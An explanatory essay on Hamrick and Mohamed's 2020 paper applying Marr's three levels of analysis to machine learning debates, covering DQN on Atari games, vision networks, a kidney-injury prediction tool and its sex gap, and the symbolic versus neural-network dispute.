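# Hamrick and Mohamed's "Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning" (2020)

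## Marr's levels and the debates the paper addressed

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, is a short position paper about how machine learning researchers argue with one another. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs acquire abilities from data rather than follow hand-written rules. Hamrick and Mohamed, both then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that debates in the field repeat without resolution partly because participants start from different frames of reference. As a shared frame, they proposed the three levels at which the vision researcher David Marr analysed information-processing systems. These levels come from cognitive science, the study of how intelligent systems produce behaviour. Hamrick and Mohamed supported their proposal with four worked examples and ran no experiments.

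Hamrick and Mohamed presented the paper on 26 April 2020 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which took place online through recorded talks, chat rooms and Zoom meetings. The workshop's programme, ICLR's *Bridging AI and Cognitive Science (BAICS)* (2020), lists it as a spotlight in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track. The organisers' opening slides, *Bridging AI & Cognitive Science* by Hamrick, Nematzadeh and colleagues, described that track as a place for longer-term ideas and position papers. The workshop received 63 submissions and accepted 43, of which 16 were spotlights. The organisers decided on acceptance and format from two reviews of each submission. Hamrick was one of the six organisers. Mohamed was senior program chair of the whole conference, according to ICLR's *Eighth International Conference on Learning Representations* (2020).

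### Three levels and a cash register

Marr explained the levels in his book *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register. At the most abstract level, the register does arithmetic. It takes in prices and returns their total, which is determined by the theory of addition. Addition has the same properties however the numbers are written: *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, grouping doesn't affect the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that adds with it to make zero.

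Marr also asked why the register adds rather than, say, multiplies, and he found the reason in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with a loaf should cost the same as the loaf. (Multiplication fails here, because the price of the loaf times zero is zero.) The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer's spending at zero. Together these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation. Explanations of what a system computes and why belong to the computational level.

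A working register also needs a representation, which encodes the numbers, and a procedure that turns the encoded prices into an encoded total. Both belong to the algorithmic level. Suppose the prices are 37 and 25. In Arabic numerals, the usual method is to add 7 and 5, write 2, carry 1, and then add 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 62. In binary, the prices are 100101 and 11001, and the same right-to-left method, carrying at two instead of ten, gives 111110, which is also 62. With Roman numerals, one can instead pool the symbols of XXXVII and XXV, exchange two Vs for an X and then five Xs for an L, and read off LXII. The procedure can also vary within one representation, since someone using Arabic numerals could count up from 37 in ones, though more slowly. All of these methods serve the same goal, but the choice of representation affects which information is easy to see and which is harder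 to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary.

The implementation level concerns the physical device or, for a program, the software and the machine it runs on. A cash register may add with gears or chips. Marr observed that a child who adds two numbers on paper, carrying where necessary, may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in a supermarket cash register. His other example was a machine built from wooden Tinkertoys that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

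Marr thought that each level raises questions largely independent of the other two, though hardware does favour some algorithms. He noted that nerve fibres are easy to grow, so brains can have far more connections than conventional circuits and suit procedures that do many things at once. He used the separation between levels to sort objections. People often told him that a computer could not do what a brain does, because a brain works in parallel and a computer works one step at a time. Marr answered that this is a difference at the algorithmic level. Anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run in sequence, so the difference is no reason to think a computer can't perform the same tasks. Hamrick and Mohamed wanted machine learning researchers to use the levels in the same way, to identify which level an objection concerns.

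Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stressed that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of organisation, so they do not rank a whole above its parts. One can describe a complete machine at all three levels, and then do the same for any component inside it. Bechtel and Shagrir also complained that most commentators attend to what a system computes and neglect Marr's question of why. Hamrick and Mohamed's definition of the computational level covers the goal, the inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. It likewise leaves out why the goal is appropriate, although they return to that question in their examples.

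The number of levels can vary. Marr counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Hamrick and Mohamed considered splitting the algorithmic level in a similar way but kept three levels.

Hamrick and Mohamed used the example of language to show how the levels help locate a disagreement. Noam Chomsky held that the purpose of language is to structure thought, by expressing knowledge in pieces that combine and nest. Given that goal, one might suppose at the algorithmic level that people parse sentences into syntax trees, and then ask at the implementation level how neurons could encode a tree. Michael Tomasello disagrees with Chomsky about the goal because he thinks language exists for communication. Another critic might accept Chomsky's goal but find syntax trees too poor a representation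 to serve it. Both critics could reject the same parser, but an answer that satisfied one might not satisfy the other.

### Neural networks and symbolic systems

The disputes that Hamrick and Mohamed addressed were mostly about neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a critic of how the field uses these programs, describes them in *Deep Learning* (2018). Input units stand for things such as pixels or words, output units stand for possible answers, and layers of hidden units lie between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. To train a network to read handwritten digits, designers supply many correctly labeled images. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributes to the network's errors, and small adjustments to the weights then bring the outputs closer to the labels.

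The designers choose this learning procedure, but they do not write the trained network it produces. Whatever method the network has learned for telling a 2 from a 3 is stored in its weights, with no labels to explain it. Deep learning is usually defined as machine learning with networks that have several hidden layers.

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as grammars, formal logic and most ordinary software do. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, reduced the idea to variables, the values they can take, the binding of a value to a variable, and operations over variables. The rule *y* = *x* + 2 holds for every number, including numbers the program has never processed, because its author stated it for *x* and not for a list of examples. Marcus conceded that such machinery lacks an account of learning. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and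 Geoffrey Hinton later contrasted a logic-inspired tradition, which treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence, with their own brain-inspired one, which gives that role to learning representations from data.

### The disputes of 2018 to 2020

In his 2018 critique, Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity, its difficulty with hierarchical structure and its inability to distinguish causation from correlation. As evidence, he cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on programs that answer questions about a passage of text. When they inserted a distracting sentence into the passages, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

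Marcus thought a single problem lay behind most of the ten concerns, and he had demonstrated it on small networks in 1997. He trained them to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks learned their examples and gave correct answers for other even numbers, but given 15 they returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never been trained to produce a 1, and what the units for the other digits had learned did not carry over to it. Marcus concluded that networks of this type do well close to their training examples and fail outside them. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but as one tool among many.

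Han (2018), in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, was already predicting by 6 January that more Twitter debates about AI would follow that year. In November, LeCun and Marcus argued over the same issues on Twitter, and Google's Jeff Dean was among those who joined in, as The Next Web reported in *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*. The dispute continued through 2019. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical episode from that October, when OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Marcus pointed out that Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional symbolic procedure, had worked out the solution, and that deep learning had only controlled the fingers. Others replied that with more training the system could have learned to solve the cube too.

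On 23 December 2019, Marcus and Bengio debated publicly at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. A year later, in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether deep learning and big data would be enough by themselves for artificial general intelligence. According to Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, the two found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but disagreed about terminology and the history of the methods.

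The argument then turned mainly to what "deep learning" means. The organiser's page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists a post by Marcus on 26 December about deep learning's "pivot", a reply from Bengio the same day, a rejoinder from Marcus and a definition of deep learning from Bengio on the 27th, and another post by Marcus on 1 January. In a conversation published by MIT Technology Review in March 2020, Marcus recalled Bengio saying in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. That is an opponent's paraphrase, but Bengio also used the term broadly in the exchange after the debate. In a passage that Marcus quoted in *The Next Decade in AI*, Bengio said he was betting that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" on a substrate very different from that of classical AI.

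In February 2020, LeCun gave his own definition of deep learning after noticing confusion about the term on social media. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), he defined it as connecting adjustable modules in a graph of computations and tuning their parameters for a task with a gradient-based method, which changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. He added that the limitations people attribute to deep learning are actually limitations of supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples.

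The wording of these definitions affects how people interpret the same result. Marcus had described deep learning, as people mainly used it, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns with many-layered networks. By that description, a failure at open-ended reasoning shows a limit of deep learning. LeCun's definition covers how engineers build and tune a system but leaves the task open, so the same failure is evidence only against the systems they have built so far. A network that learned to manipulate symbols could count as a concession to the symbolic camp on Marcus's account and as another success for deep learning on LeCun's or Bengio's, a difference that no experiment could settle.

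### The diagnosis and the remedy

Hamrick and Mohamed opened with questions from these debates: what exactly deep learning is, whether it can ever be symbolic, whether it is enough for artificial general intelligence, and whether people can trust it where the stakes are high. They cited Marcus's critique and thanked people on Twitter for views that had helped inspire the paper. They did not mention the Montreal debate, though it is part of the paper's background.

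Hamrick and Mohamed argued that such discussions stall partly because the participants have no common framework for grounding and comparing arguments and evidence. They did not measure this, but cognitive scientists had noticed something similar in their own field. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, wrote that every scientist has a preferred level of analysis and that this preference determines even what counts as evidence. In a small example from the *MIT Technology Review* conversation, Marcus and the other guest, Danny Lange, argued for a while about deep learning and the human brain before the interviewer remarked that they seemed to disagree about the goal of AI.

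As a remedy, Hamrick and Mohamed proposed a return to conceptual frameworks, which are mental models of how a piece of work fits into the larger aims of a field. They wrote that early researchers in computer science, engineering and cognitive science had struggled in the same way and had developed such frameworks in response. Machine learning already had some informal ones. Its researchers commonly think of a problem in terms of an architecture, the network that transforms the data, and a loss, the measure of error that drives the training. Software engineers separate the algorithm from the software and the software from the hardware. Hamrick and Mohamed found both schemes useful but too narrow, since neither covers the full range from a system's goal to its physical realisation.

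The historical precedent is weaker than Hamrick and Mohamed made it sound. They cited the frameworks of Chomsky, Marr, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, among others, without showing that any of these had ended a dispute. Marr's own scheme became disputed. More than thirty years after *Vision*, Bechtel and Shagrir were still defending the need for all three levels, and they listed several incompatible readings of the computational level and added their own. Some of the dispute over deep learning was also about facts. For example, whether a network trained on even numbers can handle odd ones has to be tested, whatever vocabulary the two sides use.

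In February 2020, two months before the workshop, Marcus, one of the debaters, had already invoked Marr's levels in *The Next Decade in AI*. He used them to argue that a computation can have many implementations, so nobody can tell at a glance whether a neural network is manipulating symbols. Hamrick and Mohamed could reply that a framework helps only when both sides use it. They did not expect theirs to produce agreement, and told readers that methods could be sorted into levels in other ways. They welcomed disagreement about the sorting because arguing over where something belongs reveals differing assumptions. This makes the proposal hard to refute with a counterexample, since a disputed classification supports it as much as an accepted one does.

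## How the paper analyses a game-playing agent, a vision network and a hospital tool

The first of Hamrick and Mohamed's four examples is a game-playing agent, the second a vision network inside that agent, and the last a tool for hospital records. (The third, on the travelling-salesman problem, concerns the dispute over symbols.)

### A game-playing agent

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a program that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. It learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards such as points, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, given what it observes. Hamrick and Mohamed express this goal with the Bellman equation. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, meaning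 the future reward the agent can expect if it plays as well as possible afterwards. Correct values satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The discount *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over any chance outcomes. So an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent with all the correct values could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

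The equation defines the correct values but not a method for finding them. DQN uses Q-learning, which belongs to the algorithmic level. After each action, Q-learning computes a target from the reward and the current estimate for the best next action, and then moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose the old estimate is 9, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 9 to 9.19.

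An alternative procedure called SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, which may be a random move made to explore the game. If that action has an estimated value of 8, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, and the estimate falls from 9 to 8.992. Hamrick and Mohamed treat the two procedures as different ways of reaching the same goal. This simplifies a little, because SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploratory moves, so the two procedures estimate the same values only once the agent stops exploring.

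The implementation level covers how the software carries out Q-learning. A table with an entry for every possible screen would be far too large, so DQN uses a neural network that takes in screen images and outputs a value for each action. An update changes the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target, which also alters its outputs for other screens. Hamrick and Mohamed place the network's architecture at this level, along with the optimizer, which turns errors into weight changes. They also include two components that stabilize training. The replay buffer stores past experience so that the program can train on a random mix of it. The target network, an older copy of the main network, computes the targets so that they don't shift with every update. One could also call these two components part of the algorithm.

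### The complaint about the paddle

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a widely circulated video, DQN "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus disagreed, arguing that DQN had learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations and had no robust concept of a wall or a paddle.

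Hamrick and Mohamed found two separate complaints in this apparently general criticism of deep reinforcement learning. At the computational level, the complaint is that DQN has the wrong goal, because its designers asked it to maximise a score rather than learn about objects. They could make discovering objects part of the objective whether or not the system uses deep learning. At the implementation level, the complaint is that the network encodes each image as a pattern spread across many units, which may be poorly suited to representing separate objects that can be recombined. The remedy would be a different kind of network. Someone who defends DQN by saying that it was built only to score points has answered only the complaint about its goal.

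This is the most persuasive example in the paper, though the second complaint does not fit its level well. Hamrick and Mohamed define the algorithmic level as covering representations, but they discuss the network's representations under implementation. They also omit a possible complaint about the procedure. Q-learning estimates how good each action is without learning how the game works, so an agent may have nothing to reason with when the game changes.

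### Tests on altered games

Marcus based his complaint partly on an experiment in *Schema Networks* (2017), by Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious. They trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, Schema Networks, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backwards from a desired reward. Schema Networks received a description of the objects on the screen, so they also trained a version of A3C with extra inputs marking the shapes and the parts of the paddle. The average scores were as follows.

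| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised by a few pixels | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Information about objects seems to have helped A3C with the raised paddle, although its scores varied so widely that the gain is uncertain. It made no real difference with the extra wall or the reappearing bricks, so a poor representation can't be the whole explanation. The success of Schema Networks doesn't show that A3C's goal was the problem either, because the two systems differ in goal, representation and procedure. The experiment also doesn't show how far the alterations lowered A3C's performance, because Kansky and colleagues trained it on only 200,000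 frames and reported no score for it on the standard game.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a larger test that included DQN. They took most of the agents already trained from official repositories and trained the rest themselves. Every agent had been trained on 200 million frames of the original games. They then altered the games by changing values in the console's memory. Their test suite, *HackAtari*, had 50 variations on 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 on 33 games by 2025. Most of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

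About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents mostly did worse on the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

Some of these results support the complaint about the network. Several agents with different learning algorithms used the same type of network, and all did badly. IMPALA has a more complex network, and its average across a wider set of variations stayed above expert human level. Blüml and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the algorithm. However, IMPALA also trains differently, and elsewhere in their paper they attribute its success to that. Agents that received objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour but did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

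In Pong, the goal of maximising the score gives an agent no reason to follow the ball itself. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent, and this shortcut earns full reward in the original game. Earlier research that Blüml and colleagues cite found that both deep learning and symbolic agents relied on the shortcut and performed worse when the opponent was hidden or behaved differently. Neither of Hamrick and Mohamed's remedies clearly solves this, since the opponent's paddle is also an object and an agent that represents objects well could still rely on it. A more direct remedy might be to train agents on games in which the opponent does not always follow the ball. That would change the training data, which Hamrick and Mohamed do not discuss until the hospital example.

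These tests support Marcus's observation that the agents' skills are narrow, but they do not show which of the two readings is right, because neither group changed the objective while keeping the network and the learning procedure the same. The levels make it clear that this experiment is missing.

### From the agent to its vision network

The network that processes DQN's screen images is part of the agent's implementation, but Hamrick and Mohamed also analyse it as a system in its own right, which they call zooming in. At the computational level, the network's goal is to turn spatial data such as images into a compact description that stays the same under certain changes, such as an object moving across the picture. At the algorithmic level, it does this with a convolutional network, which could have one of several designs or be replaced by another kind of network. The implementation level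 concerns the hardware, including how many graphics processors to use and what to do when the network is too large for their memory.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. For example, a filter that adds each pair of neighbouring pixels turns the row 0 1 1 0 0 0 into 1 2 1 0 0. If the bright patch moves two places to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 1 0 and the outputs become 0 0 1 2 1, so the pattern of outputs moves with the patch. If the network then keeps only the largest output, it gets 2 in both cases. This is translational invariance, which means that the result does not depend on where the object is.

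Invariance of this kind suits a program that has to detect a cat anywhere in a picture, but not one that has to locate the cat, because the largest output no longer carries its position. Hamrick and Mohamed use this contrast to show how zooming can reveal a mismatch between what a component does and what the larger system needs.

Hamrick and Mohamed did not apply this check to DQN, where it would have been informative. A Breakout player has to know where the ball is in relation to the paddle, so a fully invariant description of the screen would be useless. DQN's designers avoided this problem by leaving out the pooling layers that many vision networks use to discard position. DQN's network is convolutional, but its goal within the agent differs from the general goal Hamrick and Mohamed give for vision networks. A component's goal therefore depends on the system around it, and someone who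 studies the component in isolation can misidentify that goal.

### A tool for hospital records

The last example is a tool that uses electronic health records to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Hamrick and Mohamed say its goal is to improve patients' outcomes through these predictions. At the computational level, designers have to ask which predictions leave enough time to act and what unintended effects the tool might have. The algorithmic level covers how they collect and encode the data and which predictive model they choose, such as logistic regression. In the DQN example, the predictive network was instead part of the implementation. Here, the implementation level covers security, compatibility with other systems and changes in staff behaviour after deployment.

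As one example, Hamrick and Mohamed cite the system in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, by Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019), with Mohamed as last author. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and early treatment can improve a patient's chances. Tomašev and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It predicted 55.8% of injuries among hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every correct one.

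The system divides each patient's history into six-hour blocks. Hamrick and Mohamed use this block length as their example of an algorithmic choice that affects the predictions, the analysis of performance and the eventual deployment. The block length can also affect alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore warnings when they get too many. *Machine learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury (AKI)* describes a system for children that makes a prediction only every six hours, partly because fewer predictions mean fewer possible alerts.

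Hamrick and Mohamed discuss alert fatigue at two levels. Designers can ask how a tool should fit into existing care, which is a computational-level question, or filter its alerts at the implementation level. The kidney system shows why the computational-level question matters. According to *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury*, it would raise alerts for fewer than 3% of inpatients a day, but 49% of its false alerts concerned patients who did have a kidney injury during the same hospital stay. Many of these alerts came more than 48 hours too early or after the injury had begun. A very early warning may still be useful to a doctor, so the number of false alerts depends partly on how designers define a useful prediction, which filtering can't settle.

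### Biased data and the kidney system

Hamrick and Mohamed suggest asking whether bias in the data comes from clinical constraints, at the computational level, or from choices about data and methods, at the algorithmic level. The kidney system is a good test because about 94% of the patients in its training data were men. It detected 56.0% of injuries in men but only 44.8% in women.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined this difference in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. The original system was not publicly available, and the VA's computers lacked the processors needed to train such a network efficiently, so they built a simpler version using decision trees, a method Tomašev and colleagues had also tried. They trained the model on about two thirds of the records of 278,813 veterans' hospital stays and tested it on a separate fifth.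 They also tested it on patients at the University of Michigan, where women accounted for half the stays.

Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, reports the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that leads to injury than to one that does not. Guessing would score 50%. For injuries of any severity, the model scored 82.0% on veterans and 84.7% at Michigan, where it did about equally well for both sexes. For severe injuries, it did clearly worse for women than for men, scoring 71.1% and 83.9% among veterans and 76.3% and 82.7% at Michigan.

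The shortage of women in the training data was apparently not the only cause of the gap, because training on more women did not narrow it everywhere. Cao and colleagues continued the training with Michigan data, which added 10 trees to the original 160. At Michigan, the scores for severe injuries rose to 85.5% for women and 88.6% for men. Among veterans, they fell to 69.1% for women and 82.8% for men, which slightly widened the gap. Cao and colleagues then tested the model on Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in average age, race and rates of kidney and heart disease. The model did about as well on them as on other Michigan women.

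Cao inferred that differences in how the VA treats women were a more likely explanation than differences between the patients, but the researchers did not examine the treatment itself. Only 94 women among all the veterans developed severe injuries, so the scores for women are imprecise and the small widening of the gap could be due to chance. The fact that the gap did not narrow is more informative. In Hamrick and Mohamed's terms, an algorithmic remedy appears to have worked in one health system and not in the other, which points to a cause in the clinical setting.

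### The social setting

Hamrick and Mohamed acknowledge that Marr's levels do not explicitly cover the social role of computer systems. They point to work by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and the cognitive scientist Ron Sun for alternative hierarchies that include interactions between systems and the social and cultural processes around them. They write that an ideal framework for machine learning would have to include these too, and they offer Marr's levels as a starting point.

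One possible fix is to state the goal more broadly. Marr's example allows this, since he used shoppers' expectations of a bill to explain why a cash register adds. The hospital tool already has a broad goal, which is to improve patients' outcomes. This is a better goal than accurate prediction because designers then have to ask who will receive an alert and what that person can do. Cao cites evidence that automatic alerts sent at the onset of kidney injury do little to change its course, and notes that the VA had not put the 2019 system into use. When that system was published, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested a prospective clinical study to assess the effect of such tools in practice.

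Even with a broader goal, patients, doctors and hospital managers may want different things from the same tool, and the computational level doesn't provide a way to choose between those aims. How well a tool works can also depend on the setting, even when its goal, algorithm and software stay the same. Cao found that the original tree-based model's AUC ranged from 61.5% to 98.5% across VA hospitals. Small numbers of patients may account for some of that range, but a description of the model at three levels would be the same for every hospital.

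A better repair is to treat the whole hospital ward, including its staff, routines and software, as the system under study. The way doctors order tests and respond to alerts then becomes part of the algorithm, and the analysis includes differences between hospitals. This requires no more flexibility than Hamrick and Mohamed already claim for the levels, but it makes the computational level harder to apply. DQN's designers could write its goal as an equation, whereas a ward has no single designer and its staff may not agree on its purpose.

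## Whether the levels settle the dispute over symbols and neural networks

Hamrick and Mohamed use their remaining example to examine how symbolic systems and neural networks relate, the question behind the debate between Bengio and Marcus. The example is the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. Computer scientists have traditionally solved it with symbolic programs.

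### A tour of four cities

Suppose the salesman lives in city A and has to visit B, C and D. The road distances in kilometres are as follows.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| B | | 30 | 40 |
| C | | | 45 |

Ignoring direction, there are only three possible tours. A–B–C–D–A is 150 km long, A–B–D–C–A is 140 km and A–C–B–D–A is 160 km, so the salesman should take the 140 km tour. With ten cities there are 181,440 tours, and with twenty there are about 61 quadrillion. There are better methods than checking every tour, but in the worst case all known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

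At the computational level, the goal is to find the shortest tour. Because finding an exact answer can take so long, Hamrick and Mohamed allow the goal to be finding a nearly shortest tour quickly. At the algorithmic level, designers choose a representation and a procedure. They could translate the problem into another of the same class, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. More commonly, they use heuristic search, in which a rule of thumb, the heuristic, guides the program towards promising tours. Hamrick and Mohamed place the heuristic itself at the implementation level. Programmers usually write it by hand, but a neural network can also provide it.

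A simple search of this kind keeps a list of the cities visited so far, scores each remaining city, adds the one with the best score, and repeats. A hand-written heuristic might always give the nearest city the best score. Starting from A, the search would then visit B, C and D, and the long trip home would bring the total to 150 km. A network trained on many maps might learn that leaving distant cities until last can make the tour longer. It could then score D above C when the search reaches B, and the search would find the 140 km tour. The rest of the program, including the rule against visiting a city twice, would stay the same.

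Hamrick and Mohamed conclude that many systems already combine symbolic and neural parts, at different levels, so "symbolic reasoning" versus "deep learning" may be the wrong debate. They would rather ask whether the goal is right, whether the algorithm suits it, and whether the network is suited to learning or carrying out the algorithm.

The example shows that one system can contain both symbols and neural networks, but Bengio and Marcus had already found common ground on such hybrids. It doesn't answer the harder question of whether a network can do the symbolic part by itself, because programmers wrote that part.

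It is also doubtful that the heuristic belongs to the implementation level. Marr's cash register can follow the same procedure whether it uses gears or chips. But changing the heuristic changes the order in which the search considers cities, and can change the tour it finds, so the heuristic looks like part of the procedure. In that case, the symbolic and neural parts are both at the algorithmic level. Hamrick and Mohamed could answer that the algorithm is heuristic search, whatever the heuristic. That would match their treatment of DQN, but it would make the network part of the implementation by definition.

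### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also use Marr's levels to resolve the dispute, but they assign them differently, with symbolic systems at the computational level and neural processes at the algorithmic level. Their main subject is the human mind.

Researchers have often inferred that people think in symbols from the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now have similar abilities. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared in none of its training sentences. Language models' new sentences also generally follow the rules of syntax. These abilities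 therefore no longer show that human thinking is symbolic at the algorithmic level.

However, the networks acquired these abilities from material that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. On this view, a grammar or a logic describes the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, and neural processes approximate the solution. Some errors fit this account. People and language models are both worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when their knowledge of the world interferes, which one would not expect from a system that simply applied rules of logic.

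Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks still differ from people. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas estimates for human learners range from 10 million to 100 million. They also allow that networks may produce these abilities by implementing a symbolic system internally, which would put symbols back at the algorithmic level.

The two assignments do not contradict each other, because they describe different systems. In the salesman program, people wrote a symbolic search and a network fills in one part of it. In a language model, training produced the whole procedure. The salesman program's network, analyzed on its own, would also have a goal and an algorithm. But neither assignment establishes where symbols belong in general. If a single network were trained to output complete tours with no hand-written search, both groups could state its goal in the mathematics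 of graphs, but they would have to look inside it to find out whether its algorithm was symbolic.

### The same dispute in the 1980s

Psychologists had already argued over which level neural networks occupy. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a network model of memory in which each memory is a pattern spread across many units. According to their 1985 reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, the psychologist Donald Broadbent accepted that memory was probably distributed in this way but considered this a matter of implementation. He thought psychology was concerned only with the computational level.

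Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where their model competed with other theories of memory. Two methods of sorting a list, for example, can give the same result even though one takes far longer on long lists. The methods are equivalent at the computational level, but a psychologist who wants to know how people sort things has to tell them apart.

Some of their colleagues compared a network to the low-level code that a computer generates from a program in a more readable language such as Pascal. If the two are equivalent, psychologists may as well study the readable version. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two are guaranteed to match exactly only when someone wrote the Pascal program first. Nobody wrote such a program for the brain, so a symbolic description of it may only be approximate, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum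 theory. This also helps explain why Hamrick and Mohamed assign the levels differently from Griffiths and colleagues, since a person wrote the salesman's search but nobody wrote the procedure that a language model follows.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) defended the symbolic side. It compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. This rule works for any such expression because P is literally a part of it. In the network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to those of its label, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

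Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks without such structure fail as a theory of thinking. They had no objection in principle to networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbolic thinking, but a theory of that kind would leave the symbolic theory intact.

The salesman example follows this second reading, with symbols in the algorithm and a network at the level below. Symbolic theorists had been willing to accept that arrangement since 1988, while Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected it for the mind. Griffiths and colleagues are closer to Rumelhart and McClelland. Assigning a network to a level can therefore mean taking a side in the dispute, so the levels do not provide a neutral way to settle it. They do make it more precise by turning it into the question of whether a given network's internal representations have parts that its processing uses.

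### Pillow and Lengyel on the value of the levels

At a symposium on Marr's legacy in September 2019, the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated whether the levels are useful. *The Journal of Physiology* published their arguments in 2024.

Pillow (2024), in *Cross Talk opposing view*, wrote that he had admired the levels for years before turning against them. He objected that Marr favoured the computational level and wanted scientists to start there. Starting there worked for locating a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, where a 1948 theory predicted circuits that researchers later found. It worked badly for recognising objects. Marr's own approach to vision led to dead ends, and programs that learn from large datasets overtook it.

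Pillow also doubted that the levels can be separated in a brain, where the pattern of connections may itself be the computation. He found the scheme arbitrary, and his example was recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next by feeding their activity back into themselves. Neuroscientists often use these networks as models of the brain. Some have placed them at the computational level, but Pillow thought one could argue for any of the three levels.

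Lengyel argues in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* that the levels remain valuable nearly 40 years after Marr's book. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe his position as a pluralist one that builds on Marr's insight and extends it to contemporary computational neuroscience. A pluralist can keep Marr's distinctions without always starting at the computational level. Rumelhart and McClelland did this in 1985, and Love later recommended working outwards from the algorithmic level, although he doubted that the distinctions would remain necessary.

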